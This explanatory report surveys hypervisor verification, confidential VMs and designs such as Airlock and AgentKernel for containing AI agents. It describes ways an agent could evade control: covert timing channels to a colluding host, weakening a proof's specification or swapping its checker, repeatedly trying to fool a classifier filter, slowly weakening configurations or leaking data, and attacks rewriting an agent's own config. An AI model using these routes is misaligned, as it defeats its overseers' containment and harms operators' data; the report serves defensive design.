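In most tests with real applications, SeKVM was less than 10% slower than running directly on the hardware, and about as fast as ordinary KVM. Sending large amounts of data over the network slowed down the most, because the guest had to call KCore to share each packet with Linux.

The detailed hardware model helped limit the performance overhead. Processors can label cached address translations with the guest they belong to, so a hypervisor need not clear them every time it switches guests. If the proof had not covered these labels, KCore would have had to clear the cached translations at each switch. Li and colleagues measured up to 70% additional overhead when they tried this.

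Under SeKVM, an attacker who took over the Linux host kernel through its network code, as in PwnEscape, would control KServ but still could not read other guests' memory. This protection would be a large gain for a cloud service with many customers on one machine. It would help much less on a developer's own computer, because the private files are usually on the Linux host, which SeKVM does not protect. To protect those files, the developer would have to move them into a separate guest.

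SeKVM also does not keep an agent off the network. KServ runs the network drivers and any firewall on the host, so an agent that controlled KServ could send out any data it already had. The agent could also stop other guests from running, because Linux still schedules them. SeKVM's theorems cover the confidentiality and integrity of guests' data, which is not enough to confine an agent.

### Google's pKVM: tested and certified, but not proved

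Google uses a similar design in Android phones. The Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* describes protected KVM (pKVM) as an extension of KVM that can restrict access to guests marked as protected. pKVM runs at the hypervisor level, and Android's Linux kernel runs at a lower privilege level. Once the phone has started, pKVM treats the kernel as untrusted. Google has shipped pKVM since Android 13.

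pKVM has about 11,000 lines of code, roughly the size of seL4, but no proof of correctness. Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Android Shell*, chose a cheaper method, partly funded by Google. They wrote a specification in C that a computer can run. During a test, it calculates what state the hypervisor should be in after each call and compares this with the actual state. Their random tester made about 200,000 calls an hour for up to 24 hours. Even several million calls are only a sample of the possible ones, so the method can find errors but cannot rule them out.

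The researchers found five bugs in pKVM, one of which would have let a malicious Android kernel erase memory. They found four while reading the code to write the specification and one by running the tests. The random tests also found nine errors in the specification. The project took about one person-year, compared with roughly 30 for developing pKVM. It did not cover device access, the IOMMU or side channels.

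On 12 August 2025, Google announced that pKVM had been certified at level 5 of SESIP, a scheme for assessing the security of connected devices (*Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level*, 2025). The testing company DEKRA carried out the evaluation, and TrustCB granted the certificate (DEKRA, *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices*, 2025). Level 5 includes the most demanding class of penetration testing in the international Common Criteria standard. According to Google, this means that pKVM resists skilled and well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. The certificate records expert judgement after a serious search for weaknesses, but it is not a mathematical proof, and the evaluators could have missed a flaw.

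Google expects protected guests to run AI models that work with very personal data. In that case the hypervisor protects the model and its data from the rest of the phone, and protects Android from the guest.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon has put a formally verified component into commercial use. Its cloud servers run the Nitro Hypervisor, which had grown to include drivers and business logic and was never designed for verification. Amazon therefore wrote a small component in Rust, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and placed it beneath the hypervisor. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it must go through the engine for any operation that touches a guest's data. Amazon announced the engine in December 2025. It became generally available in June 2026 on servers with the Graviton5 processor, according to InfoQ (2026), and customers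 there cannot turn it off.

The proof shows that the verified operations always finish, return what their specification requires and cause no memory errors, and that guests' data stays private and intact. To make this practical, Amazon's developers used only a simple subset of Rust. One specification covers a virtual processor's request to switch itself on. The processor must already be running to make the request, so the engine has to return an error and leave everything else unchanged. The formal statement of even this small case is long because it has to describe all the checks that come first.

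Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs and described the work as covering "all operations". By 2026 the total had reached 330,000 lines, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues described narrower coverage, which included the main calls for managing virtual machines, guests' power management, various minor calls and part of the handling of memory faults. The developers have yet to verify PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers device signals to guests.

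Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but Amazon has verified only part of one component, the one that matters most for isolation. The device code is unverified, which is a significant gap because PCI devices can access memory directly through DMA. Amazon also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly.

Saidi says that Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Until then, customers have to rely on Amazon's description of the theorems. They also could not tell from the source alone which program a particular server had started. The Unmitigated Risk security blog post *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* argues that without evidence of what is running, a small trusted program is no safer than a large one, since an attacker could swap in a lookalike.

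The engine separates the virtual machines that Amazon rents out. If a company runs many agents inside one of them, the proof does not cover the barriers between those agents.

| System | Evidence | More than one processor core | Devices' access to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof | Not yet proved | Not proved |
| SeKVM | Proof | Proved | Proved, for Arm's IOMMU |
| pKVM | Testing against a specification, and a certificate | Mostly covered by the tests | Not covered by the tests |
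| Nitro Isolation Engine | Proof of part of the code | Locks and similar parts proved separately | Management of PCI devices not yet proved |

### Accepting a proof from an untrusted AI model

Most of the cost of these projects was skilled labour. seL4's first proof took about 1.3 person-years per thousand lines of code, and SeKVM's took about half a person-year. Language models can write both code and proofs, and could considerably reduce the labour needed.

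People can use an AI model's proofs without trusting the model, because a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL checks every step. Only a small core of the proof assistant can create theorems, and the reasoning of every other tool has to pass through that core. The seL4 Foundation gives this design, which minimises the code that people have to trust, as a reason for choosing Isabelle/HOL. If a model writes a faulty step, the core rejects it, so the mistake wastes computing time but doesn't weaken the result.

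Repeated attempts help an attacker get past a model that guards access, but when a model writes proofs they help the defender, because the checker discards invalid proofs. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

SeKVM already relied on proofs written in part by conventional automated tools. People wrote only 5,400 of the 16,500 lines of proof that link its code to the lowest specifications, but 14,700 of the 17,800 lines that connect the layers of specification to one another. A language model would help most with the proofs between layers.

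Reducing the effort needed for proofs would not make all of Linux provable. If effort still grew with the square of the specification's length, a tenfold reduction would let the same total effort cover a specification only about three times as long (√10 ≈ 3.2). That might be enough to add device handling to a small core. However, the quadratic relationship comes from proofs written by people and may not hold for proofs written by models.

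A model could still mislead its user by changing what it proves. It might weaken the specification, add a convenient assumption or use one of the placeholders that proof assistants accept for unfinished steps. To prevent this, a person has to set the theorem and the permitted assumptions in advance. The checker also has to run where the model can't alter it, or the model could replace it with a program that accepts everything.

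The trust then rests on the checker and the specification, and specifications can be long. SeKVM has 6,000 lines of specification for 3,800 lines of code. pKVM's executable specification and its supporting code have about 14,000 lines, for a hypervisor of 11,000. When there is a proof, reviewers don't have to read the whole specification, because the checker confirms that the intermediate layers fit together. They still have to read the top layer, the hardware model and the security theorem. In SeKVM, the hardware model has 1,800 lines and the group of specifications that includes the top layer has 1,700, so one person could reasonably study both.

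### Timing, hardware and changing code

The proofs model a processor as its manual describes it, which leaves out how long instructions take. They therefore don't rule out attacks that read secrets by timing memory accesses, and SeKVM's proof explicitly excludes such side channels. seL4's developers are working on a defence called time protection, but obstacles to proving it remained in June 2026 (Sison, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*). Verifying Xen in the same way would have prevented few or none of the 24 processor flaws in the Qubes bulletins. A proof's guarantees can also fail if the hardware doesn't work as specified, as in Rowhammer attacks, where rapid, repeated memory accesses change neighbouring data.

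Developers who change seL4 also have to update its proofs, which *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) describes as a continuing challenge. Users who want a new feature sometimes have to use a version without a complete proof. For instance, seL4's improved real-time version is already available, but Heiser does not expect its verification to be finished until 2027.

A small core reduces this burden if it seldom has to change. When Li and colleagues moved SeKVM from Linux 4.18 to 5.4, they changed fewer than 100 lines in KServ and nothing in KCore or its proofs. The host's owner could therefore install most Linux patches quickly without changing the verified part. pKVM's specification needed more work, because Android 15 introduced a new way of allocating memory and the developers reorganised pKVM's locks to make it faster.

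A correct hypervisor enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the speaker Anjana Rajan warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". A verified hypervisor would still have let OpenAI's agents out through the package server, because they had permission to contact it.

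## Confidential virtual machines: taking the hypervisor out of the trusted base

SeKVM and pKVM protect a guest from the Linux host by putting a small trusted layer of software beneath the host. A confidential virtual machine (VM) gets this protection from the processor and its firmware, so the guest's TCB no longer includes any of the hypervisor. AMD sells the technology as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. Arm has published a design called CCA, but no commercial chip supported it in November 2026.

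The three companies designed these systems to protect a guest from its host. Containing an AI agent is the opposite problem, because the agent is the guest and everything else needs protection from it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, addresses this by putting the agent's guard in a confidential VM too.

### How the processor keeps the host out

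*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's memory. A separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, creates an encryption key for each guest and loads it into the memory controller. The controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Software on the main cores can't read the key, so a hypervisor that maps a guest's private page reads only ciphertext. The hardware also encrypts the guest's registers whenever the guest stops running, so the hypervisor can't redirect the guest to other code, which dom0 can do on standard Xen.

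With encryption alone, the hypervisor could still swap two of a guest's encrypted pages or restore an old copy without being able to read them, because it controls which physical page lies behind each of the guest's addresses. SEV-SNP therefore adds a check that AMD's earlier versions lacked. A table records the owner of every page, and the processor consults it during memory accesses and raises a fault if the hypervisor has tampered with the mapping.

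The guest still needs the hypervisor for disks, networks and processor time. To make a request, it copies only the necessary values into an unencrypted page, and it has to treat the answer as untrusted. It can check some answers against values it recorded at launch, but for files and network traffic it has to rely on its own encryption, as under SeKVM.

Intel's TDX relies more on software. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes the TDX Module, a program that runs in a special processor mode and in memory that neither the host nor its devices can reach. The hypervisor must call this module to create a guest or give the guest memory. Arm's CCA most resembles SeKVM. The host allocates memory and schedules guests, while a small firmware program, the Realm Management Monitor, controls the guests' page tables.

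With all three systems, the host can still withhold resources from a guest or stop it. This is a drawback for a customer who rents a server, but it suits the operator of an AI agent because encryption doesn't prevent the agent from being switched off.

### What attestation proves

Before sending secrets to a confidential VM, its owner needs evidence that the protection is active and that the right software is running. Attestation supplies this evidence in the form of a statement signed by the hardware. On SEV-SNP, the Secure Processor computes a fingerprint as it loads the guest's first pages:

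*dᵢ* = H(*dᵢ₋₁*, H(*pᵢ*), *aᵢ*, *tᵢ*, *vᵢ*)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, *pᵢ* is the content of page *i*, *aᵢ* is its address, *tᵢ* its type and *vᵢ* its access permissions. Each value is computed from the previous one, so changing a single byte or loading the same pages in another order changes the final fingerprint.

The chip signs the result with a key derived from a secret in its silicon, and AMD's certificates let a remote party check the signature. The guest can add 64 bytes of its own data to the report. Including a random number from the remote party ensures that the report isn't an old copy, and including a hash of the guest's public key lets the remote party confirm that an encrypted connection ends inside that guest.

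This kind of attestation would defeat `memorysniffer`, the program that an administrator could start in Xen's dom0 after the machine had passed its checks. It would find only ciphertext in the guest's memory, so the guest's owner would no longer need to know what else runs on the host.

The fingerprint typically covers the guest's firmware, kernel, start-up files and initial processor state. It doesn't cover files that the guest loads from disk later or code that it downloads, so an agent can install new software or be compromised by a prompt injection without changing the fingerprint. Asad and colleagues also point out that a backdoored image produces a valid report. Whoever checks the report has to know in advance which fingerprint belongs to trustworthy software, and developers have to make every build of that software byte-for-byte identical.

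### Protecting an agent from its host

Moving an agent into a confidential VM does little to contain it. The host still has to isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, using much the same code as before. The operator also loses a way to supervise the agent, because the host can no longer look into its memory.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that uses confidential virtual machines for their original purpose, protecting agents and users' data from the cloud operator. Omega also uses Nvidia graphics processors with protected memory, so the operator can't read the model or its answers. It puts many agents in one SEV-SNP guest, because a separate guest for each agent took about 18 seconds to start and AMD's chips support only about 500 guests per server.

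Inside that guest, Omega uses privilege levels that SEV-SNP provides in addition to the ordinary processor rings. A monitor runs at the highest level, the code that checks agents' tool calls runs one level down, and the agents run below both. An agent therefore can't simply rewrite its policy. In tests, Omega's policies blocked a range of attacks that used tools.

But Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as expected once Omega has checked its fingerprint, and don't try to defend against later compromise. That assumption is reasonable when the main threat is a cloud operator who might swap the agent's program for another, but poor when the agent reads hostile web pages.

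### Airlock's two virtual machines

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may be hostile from the start and may take over its own VM's kernel. They also assume that the host may be compromised, as happened in the KVM escapes that partly motivated their work, and may then help the agent. The guard therefore can't safely run in the agent's VM or on the host. Airlock puts it in a second confidential VM, the Airlock VM, which holds the policy, the credentials and the logging service.

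The prototype runs OpenClaw, the agent program from the first Qubes design, under OpenShell, Nvidia's software for confining agents. The Airlock VM provides the agent's VM with a virtual file system and a virtual socket through a region of shared memory. The agent's VM has no disk or network card that it can use independently.

The researchers modified Arm's firmware to set up this region. Each VM gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by its fingerprint. If the two policies agree and the fingerprints match, the firmware maps the region into only those two VMs. It also removes any memory that the agent's VM shared with the host and prevents new sharing. Neither the agent nor the host can change the policies afterwards.

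When the agent tries to open a network connection, OpenShell's supervisor in the Airlock VM checks the destination and the type of request. It then makes the connection itself through a network card that the Airlock VM controls. The agent has only dummy passwords and keys, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in requests to approved destinations.

### The path of a file request

Suppose the agent wants to open a file and read it. The request takes these steps:

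1. The agent's program makes an ordinary system call. The kernel in its VM converts the call into a request in the format of FUSE, a Linux interface that lets an ordinary program act as a file system.
2. A driver places the request in the shared memory, along with an empty buffer for the reply.
3. The driver asks the firmware to signal the Airlock VM. The firmware checks that both policies allow the signal and raises an interrupt there without informing the host.
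4. A file server in the Airlock VM picks up the request. It refuses to follow any link that leads outside the directory set aside for the agent's VM.
5. The policy engine compares the path and the sender with its rules, then allows or refuses the request and sends a record to the log.
6. If the engine allows the request, the file server carries it out on the real disk, writes the reply into the shared memory and signals the agent's VM.

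The agent's kernel can cache data, so later reads may never reach the Airlock VM, and writes may arrive in batches. When the agent opens a file, the engine decides what the agent may do with it. For each open file, one log record then summarises the reads and writes that reach the server.

The engine relies on the agent's kernel to identify the sender of a request, which is a weak point. The user's file policy applies to the account that runs the agent, while separate, fixed rules apply to the VM's root processes. An agent that had taken over its kernel could presumably label its requests as coming from root, and the engine would then apply the root rules. The agent still could not leave its directory, but it might reach files there that the user's policy forbids. An operator who expects the kernel to be compromised should keep such files out of the directory.

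### What Airlock still trusts

The researchers counted the lines of code they added. The table groups their figures by where the code runs.

| New code | Lines | Trusted to contain the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm firmware | 629 | Yes |
| Airlock VM: file and socket servers | 4,492 | Yes |
| Airlock VM: file policy engine | 552 | Yes |
| Airlock VM: logging service | 1,731 | Yes |
| Airlock VM: connection to OpenShell | 2,055 | Yes |
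| Linux signalling driver | 1,374 | Yes, where the Airlock VM uses it |
| Other drivers in the agent's VM | 1,098 | No |
| QEMU and KVM on the host | 679 | No |

Up to 10,833 of the 12,610 new lines are therefore trusted, about as many as in the whole of seL4. But these counts leave out most of the TCB. Airlock removes the host's Linux kernel from it, but the TCB also includes the Airlock VM's own complete Linux kernel, along with the processor, the rest of the firmware and OpenShell's supervisor.

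The new kernel should be easier to defend because it doesn't have to serve other customers' guests, and the agent can reach it only through a narrow interface. But by default the kernel processes the agent's socket traffic, because this is faster than leaving the work to an ordinary program. PwnEscape exploited a similar arrangement on Firecracker hosts. Airlock can instead run its socket server as an ordinary program, which would reduce this exposure.

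### What holds when a part fails

| What the attacker controls | What Airlock still guarantees | What it no longer guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's VM | Policy checks, secrecy of the stored credentials and a complete log of the requests served | Good behaviour within the policy |
| The host, with or without the agent's VM | The same, and the secrecy and integrity of data passing between the VMs | Availability, and data on disk unless the operator adds separate protection |
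| The Airlock VM | Log records already stored outside the machine | Policy checks, credentials and later log records |

The logging service links its records with hashes and sends them to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It sends file records every two seconds by default, so an attacker who takes over the Airlock VM can erase only the last few seconds of file records. A new HTTPS connection has to wait until the ledger has stored its record, because data can't be recalled once it has been sent.

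Airlock's threat model excludes physical attacks, hardware or firmware flaws, and denial of service. Like the Qubes policies, Airlock can't detect the intent behind a permitted action.

The agent and a hostile host could still cooperate secretly. The agent's VM has to access a few device settings that the host emulates, and the agent could encode data in the values it writes or in the timing of the writes. The host could then send that data over its own network connection. But the agent could not pass on the real passwords and keys, because it never has them.

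### Measurements on a stand-in for the hardware

The researchers had no commercial CCA chip, so they tested Airlock's functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board. The board lacks CCA's hardware protections, so software imitates them, and the timings are only estimates of a real chip's speed.

| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
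| Signal between two VMs and back | 38.5 µs | 9.9 µs |
| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| 256-kilobyte message and reply | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Average agent task, in total | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Local part of the average task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |

Signals are faster because they go through the firmware instead of the host. Large transfers slow down the most, with socket throughput 51 to 70% lower than between two programs in one VM. Most file operations lost no more than 14% of their speed. The exception was programs that require every small write to reach the disk immediately, whose throughput fell by 35%.

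The task times come from 12 benchmark tasks, each run six times. Local work took a third longer, but the whole task took only 7% longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Logging raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mainly because each new HTTPS connection had to wait about a quarter of a second for the ledger.

These tests measured speed. The case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design, not on an escape test like Dinaburg's.

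### Attacks that need physical access

SEV-SNP and TDX also leave physical attacks out of their threat models, and several research groups have demonstrated such attacks. KU Leuven (2025) announced Battering RAM, an attack on Intel and AMD servers by someone with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker. According to The Hacker News, the attack uses a $50 device that works on systems with DDR4 memory and lets the attacker corrupt protected memory or replay old contents. A related attack, WireTap, could expose the keys that sign attestations for SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs.

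Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption does not protect against either attack and that it would not issue a vulnerability number. It advised customers to check how well a machine is physically protected. A machine's owner can help by identifying its platform certificates.

TEE.fail extended such attacks to newer DDR5 memory in October 2025. On Intel machines it could expose attestation keys, which let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. On AMD machines it could expose a guest's private signing keys. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel likewise left its position unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

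In September 2026, researchers disclosed DDRop, an attack that affects both SEV-SNP and TDX. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* page explains that the attack makes the processor keep using old data as if it were current. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief access to the machine, and a device that costs less than $200 to build.

Because these attacks are out of scope, cloud customers who don't trust the company running the hypervisor usually still have to trust it not to physically tamper with the server, which it also houses. The attacks are much less of a concern for someone who runs agents on their own locked-up server, because an agent has no physical access to the hardware.

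### Attacks by the host's own software

Attacks that need only software are more damaging to the vendors' claims, because these systems are meant to withstand a hostile host. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues), *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) all describe attacks that break SEV-SNP without physical access to the machine. The table also includes an attack on TDX, to which Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026), and two on SEV-SNP that The Hacker News reported in November.

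| Attack, all 2026 | Access needed | Effect | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, January | Privileged control of the host | Running code inside an AMD guest | AMD issued updates |
| TDXRay, April | Control of the host | Inferring data from an Intel guest | Guest software can prevent it by following Intel's guidance |
| Fabricked, April | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Reading and changing an AMD guest's memory, and forging attestations | AMD acknowledged the flaw and planned a vulnerability number |
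| BadFuse, May | Control of the host and its firmware | Forging attestations on first-generation SEV-SNP chips | AMD saw no need for action |
| Skyfall, November | Hypervisor | Reading data in an AMD guest | Processor fix dated August, firmware for server makers planned for November |
| Mior, November | Hypervisor and BIOS | Reading and changing an AMD guest's memory, and forging attestations | Security firmware dated August, firmware for server makers planned for December |

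Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, also broke SEV-SNP from the hypervisor, by tricking AMD's security processor.

BadFuse undermines a safeguard that AMD introduced for exactly this kind of emergency. AMD expected attackers to break some firmware versions, so it gave each version its own signing material. In simplified form, version *v* of the firmware receives

*s*ᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*s*)

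where *s* is the chip's root secret and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function. Anyone who has the material for one version can hash it again to get the material for older versions, but can't reverse the hash to reach newer ones. After a break, a customer can therefore insist on a newer version. Shen and Qin obtained *s* itself, from which an attacker can compute the material for every version.

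On an affected chip, an attestation report that lists the latest firmware may therefore be forged. AMD took no action because it had already disclosed the flaw the attack depends on, but this doesn't help a customer who receives such a report. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on first-generation chips, so a cautious customer can refuse attestations from those.

An agent that is still inside its guest can't carry out any of these attacks as described, because it controls neither the host nor the hardware. The attacks become relevant after an escape, when Airlock is supposed to keep its policy and credentials safe from the host and depends on the chip's protection to do so. The published attacks affect AMD and Intel, not CCA, but this is weak evidence that CCA is more secure, because researchers have had no commercial CCA chip to attack.

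### Who can inspect the remaining code

Swidowski and colleagues at Google reviewed TDX with Intel's help in 2025. Version 1.5 had added 34,862 lines, about three times the size of seL4, to the TDX Module, mainly so that operators could move running guests between machines and nest one guest inside another. The team found one flaw that let a hypervisor take complete control of a guest and four that leaked the module's confidential memory. Intel fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

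Even this team could not examine the source code of MCHECK, the component that verifies the machine's configuration before TDX starts, because Intel didn't make it available. The reviewers describe MCHECK as undocumented and complex. Schlüter and colleagues had a similar problem with Intel when they wanted to study how it and AMD check the connections inside their processors. They could not analyse Intel's method, so they studied AMD's, which was better documented, and found Fabricked. The lack of a matching attack on Intel may therefore be due to how little of its design outsiders can examine.

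The vendors differ in how much of their firmware they make open. AMD published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, and Shen and Qin note that a researcher then found several errors in it. Arm's Realm Management Monitor has an open-source reference version, which is why the Airlock researchers could modify it. Bringing Airlock to AMD or Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation. Even with open firmware, customers can't check that the silicon matches its documentation.

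Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as exchanging trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". They argue that the new assumptions are at least few and explicit, which is an advantage for a customer who would otherwise have to trust a cloud company's entire staff and software. An operator who runs Xen or KVM on their own server gains less. Anyone can inspect and patch the source code of those hypervisors, but few people outside the manufacturers can inspect or repair the chips and firmware that confidential VMs depend on.

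## AI components inside the trusted base: filters, administrators, generated code and GPUs

Most of the designs described so far, from Qubes policies to confidential virtual machines, try to keep the AI model outside the trusted computing base (TCB). But people often put AI back inside by using models to screen an agent's requests, letting agents administer virtual machines, merging model-written code into hypervisors, and giving guests GPUs to run models on. In each case, the component is part of the TCB if it could break the security policy by misbehaving while everything else worked correctly, even if the design's diagram places it outside.

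### Models as security filters

Fixed rules can decide whether a program may write to a certain folder, but not whether an email gives away a trade secret, so some designers add a model to judge such questions. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a software layer between an agent and its model, tools and storage. When the agent wants to use a tool, fixed rules first check the request against what the agent and the tool may do. If the rules can't settle it, a small language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal, and may ask a person to confirm. A privileged program then gives the Linux kernel a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use, and the kernel blocks access to any others. A second classifier screens incoming text before the agent's model reads it.

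*AgentKernel* includes neither classifier in its formal list of trusted components. But when discussing limitations, Zou and colleagues put both inside the TCB and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how well the classifiers withstand attack in this role.

Whether a filter has to be trusted depends on what its approval can do. Let *D* be the set of requests that the fixed rules would allow, and *M* the set that the model approves. If every request needs both approvals, the system allows

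*D* ∩ *M*

which never includes anything outside *D*. If an attacker tricks the model into approving everything, the system is back to the fixed rules alone. If the model refuses everything, the agent can't work, which costs availability but doesn't expose any data.

Now suppose that the rules pass a set of doubtful requests, *U*, to the model and accept its answer. The system then allows

*D* ∪ (*U* ∩ *M*)

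and a model that approves everything lets in all of *U*. The model is trusted for every request in that set, and an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

The classifier for tool requests in *AgentKernel* is in this second position, because its approval can allow a request that the rules left undecided. The agent carries a signed limit on its rights, which bounds what the classifier's errors can allow, and later policies can only narrow that limit. But the rules send the classifier high-impact requests as well as ambiguous ones. If an agent's limit includes releasing software to customers, a fooled classifier could let it release the wrong software without exceeding that limit.

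The classifier for incoming text can only withhold text. If it misses a prompt injection, the agent's model may turn hostile, but the agent's tool requests still have to pass the later checks. The classifier is therefore outside the TCB for a policy about what the agent may do, but inside it for a policy that no hostile text may reach the model. No known filter can guarantee the second policy, so an operator shouldn't depend on that policy.

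*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) draws the boundary more strictly. Its TCB contains the policy engine, the sandbox controls and the audit log, but no language models, summarisers or classifiers. No action with outside effects may run until deterministic code has allowed it. Sharma and Shah concede that some policies may depend on a classifier's output, for instance when a model sorts data by sensitivity.

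By the test above, that can bring the classifier back into the trusted base. Say an agent may email any document that isn't labelled confidential, and a model assigns the labels. If the model labels the payroll as public, the policy engine will correctly let the agent send it. No other component has failed, so the model is part of the trusted base. The designer can fix this by treating every document as confidential until a person or a fixed rule clears it, and allowing the model only to restore the confidential label. A mistake by the model then can't release anything that wasn't already cleared.

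A model that can only refuse requests may still end up in the TCB. A company might give its agent access to every customer's file because a model screens the requests. The fixed rules then allow more than the company is willing to accept, so it depends on the model to block the unacceptable requests. The program that runs the model is also a risk, since it is large and reads hostile text. If it shares a process with the policy engine, a memory bug could let an attacker rewrite the rules. Running it in its own virtual machine, with no network connection and only a yes or no as output, avoids this. An online filtering service needs a network connection, and its operator can see every request it screens.

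### Agents as administrators

An agent that can create virtual machines, edit policy or install updates has some of dom0's power, so it is part of the TCB, just as a human administrator with the same power is. But an agent that handles alerts has to read logs and error messages, and guests can write some of that text. A hostile guest could therefore put instructions to the agent in it, much as a guest could use a malformed disk to attack pygrub in dom0.

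A right is safe to delegate if fixed code can check every use of it against a limit that the agent can't change, and if no series of permitted uses can exceed that limit. The tags in qubes-mcp and the restricted Toolstack in Xoar both follow this principle. Zou and colleagues state it for agents that delegate work to other agents. If *R*₀ is the first agent's set of rights and *R*ₙ that of the last in the chain, then

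*R*ₙ ⊆ *R*ₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *R*₀

The trusted software checks this before it issues a new agent's signed identity. The new agent's rights expire no later than its parent's, and revoking the parent's identity also revokes the identities of all its descendants.

Sharma and Shah also propose that each delegation include its purpose and that each log entry identify both the agent and whoever delegated the task. They point out that stopping an agent is harder than killing a process, because the agent may have requests under way and access tokens still in use. The operator's software must also cancel those requests and revoke the tokens.

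Applied to dom0's work, the principle gives roughly the following division.

| Right | Safe to delegate, if fixed code enforces it | Not safe to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Creating virtual machines | New guests from approved templates, within a quota and under the agent's own restrictions | Free choice of image, network and privileges |
| Starting and stopping guests | The agent's own guests | Guests that filter traffic or keep logs |
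| Editing policy | Adding refusals that affect only the agent's own guests | Adding permissions, or removing or reordering rules |
| Installing updates | Starting the installation of newer, signed packages from a fixed source | Choosing the source or the signing keys |
| Attaching devices | Disks and USB devices, between the agent's own guests | Devices that use DMA, unless an IOMMU confines them |
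| Copying running guests | The agent's own guests | Anyone else's, because the copy includes their memory |
| Answering permission dialogs | None | All, because each answer can grant access |

The reasoning about filters also applies to policy edits. Adding a deny rule can only reduce access, but on Qubes, swapping the order of two existing rules can expand it.

Updates need more care, because dom0 installs them as root. The agent may help decide when to install an update, but not what it contains. Besides checking signatures, the installer must refuse to go back to an earlier version, because an old package with a known flaw also has a valid signature. An agent could also leave a flaw open by never installing the patch. A timer that installs the patch after a fixed number of days prevents this.

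Checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over time. Sharma and Shah give examples of an agent that gradually weakens a configuration or leaks data a little at a time. Fixed code can catch some of this by checking the result of every change, for instance by confirming that no guest in the agent's group has a route to the payroll network, but it can't determine whether twenty small exports add up to a theft. A statistical detector might, and it can stay outside the TCB if it can only suspend the agent and a person has to reinstate the agent.

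A signed limit also protects against an operator who later writes too permissive a policy, which Zou and colleagues consider a major advantage over ordinary policy engines. But they leave open who should write the limit. If it is too permissive, every agent in the chain may inherit the excess.

Some current agents can administer themselves. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four popular agent programs in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. In two of them, OpenClaw and IronClaw, someone whose only access was sending the agent messages could change its configuration. In OpenClaw, that person could also overwrite the agent's source code. An attacker could therefore change any security rule kept in those files.

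### Code that models write for trusted components

A model that writes a patch for Xen runs outside the TCB, but the patch runs inside it, with all of Xen's privileges. One bad patch could break the security policy unless somebody catches the mistake before release. The safety of AI-written code therefore depends mostly on the people and tools that check it.

The main argument for accepting AI-generated code is that it gets flaws fixed sooner. AI models now find flaws in Xen and Linux faster than before, and every flaw stays open until somebody writes a fix. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules, which also cover KVM, require an assistant that finds a bug to write a fix as well, because it nearly always can. The assistant should first try to produce a test that triggers the bug, and it must discard any fix that doesn't work.

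Models could also make it practical to rewrite old C code in a memory-safe language such as Rust. Some of the Xen and Qubes flaws of 2026 were in tapdisk and libfsimage, which run in dom0 and accessed memory outside their buffers. Ordinary Rust code would normally have stopped with an error, so an attacker could have crashed the program but not taken control of dom0. Rust would probably not have prevented the grant-copy flaws, in which Xen reused an old permission check, or the Qubes flaw that let a file name run as a shell command. Together, the flaws suggest that rewriting would help most in code that parses data from guests.

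The main argument against AI-generated code is that people can't review code as fast as models write it. Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, a proposal for new QEMU rules, argues that AI makes a patch easier to write but no easier to understand. It may even make review harder, because reviewers can no longer assume that the sender has thought through every line. He also mentions an "incredible uptick in security reports". According to the Linux kernel rules, maintainers likewise waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

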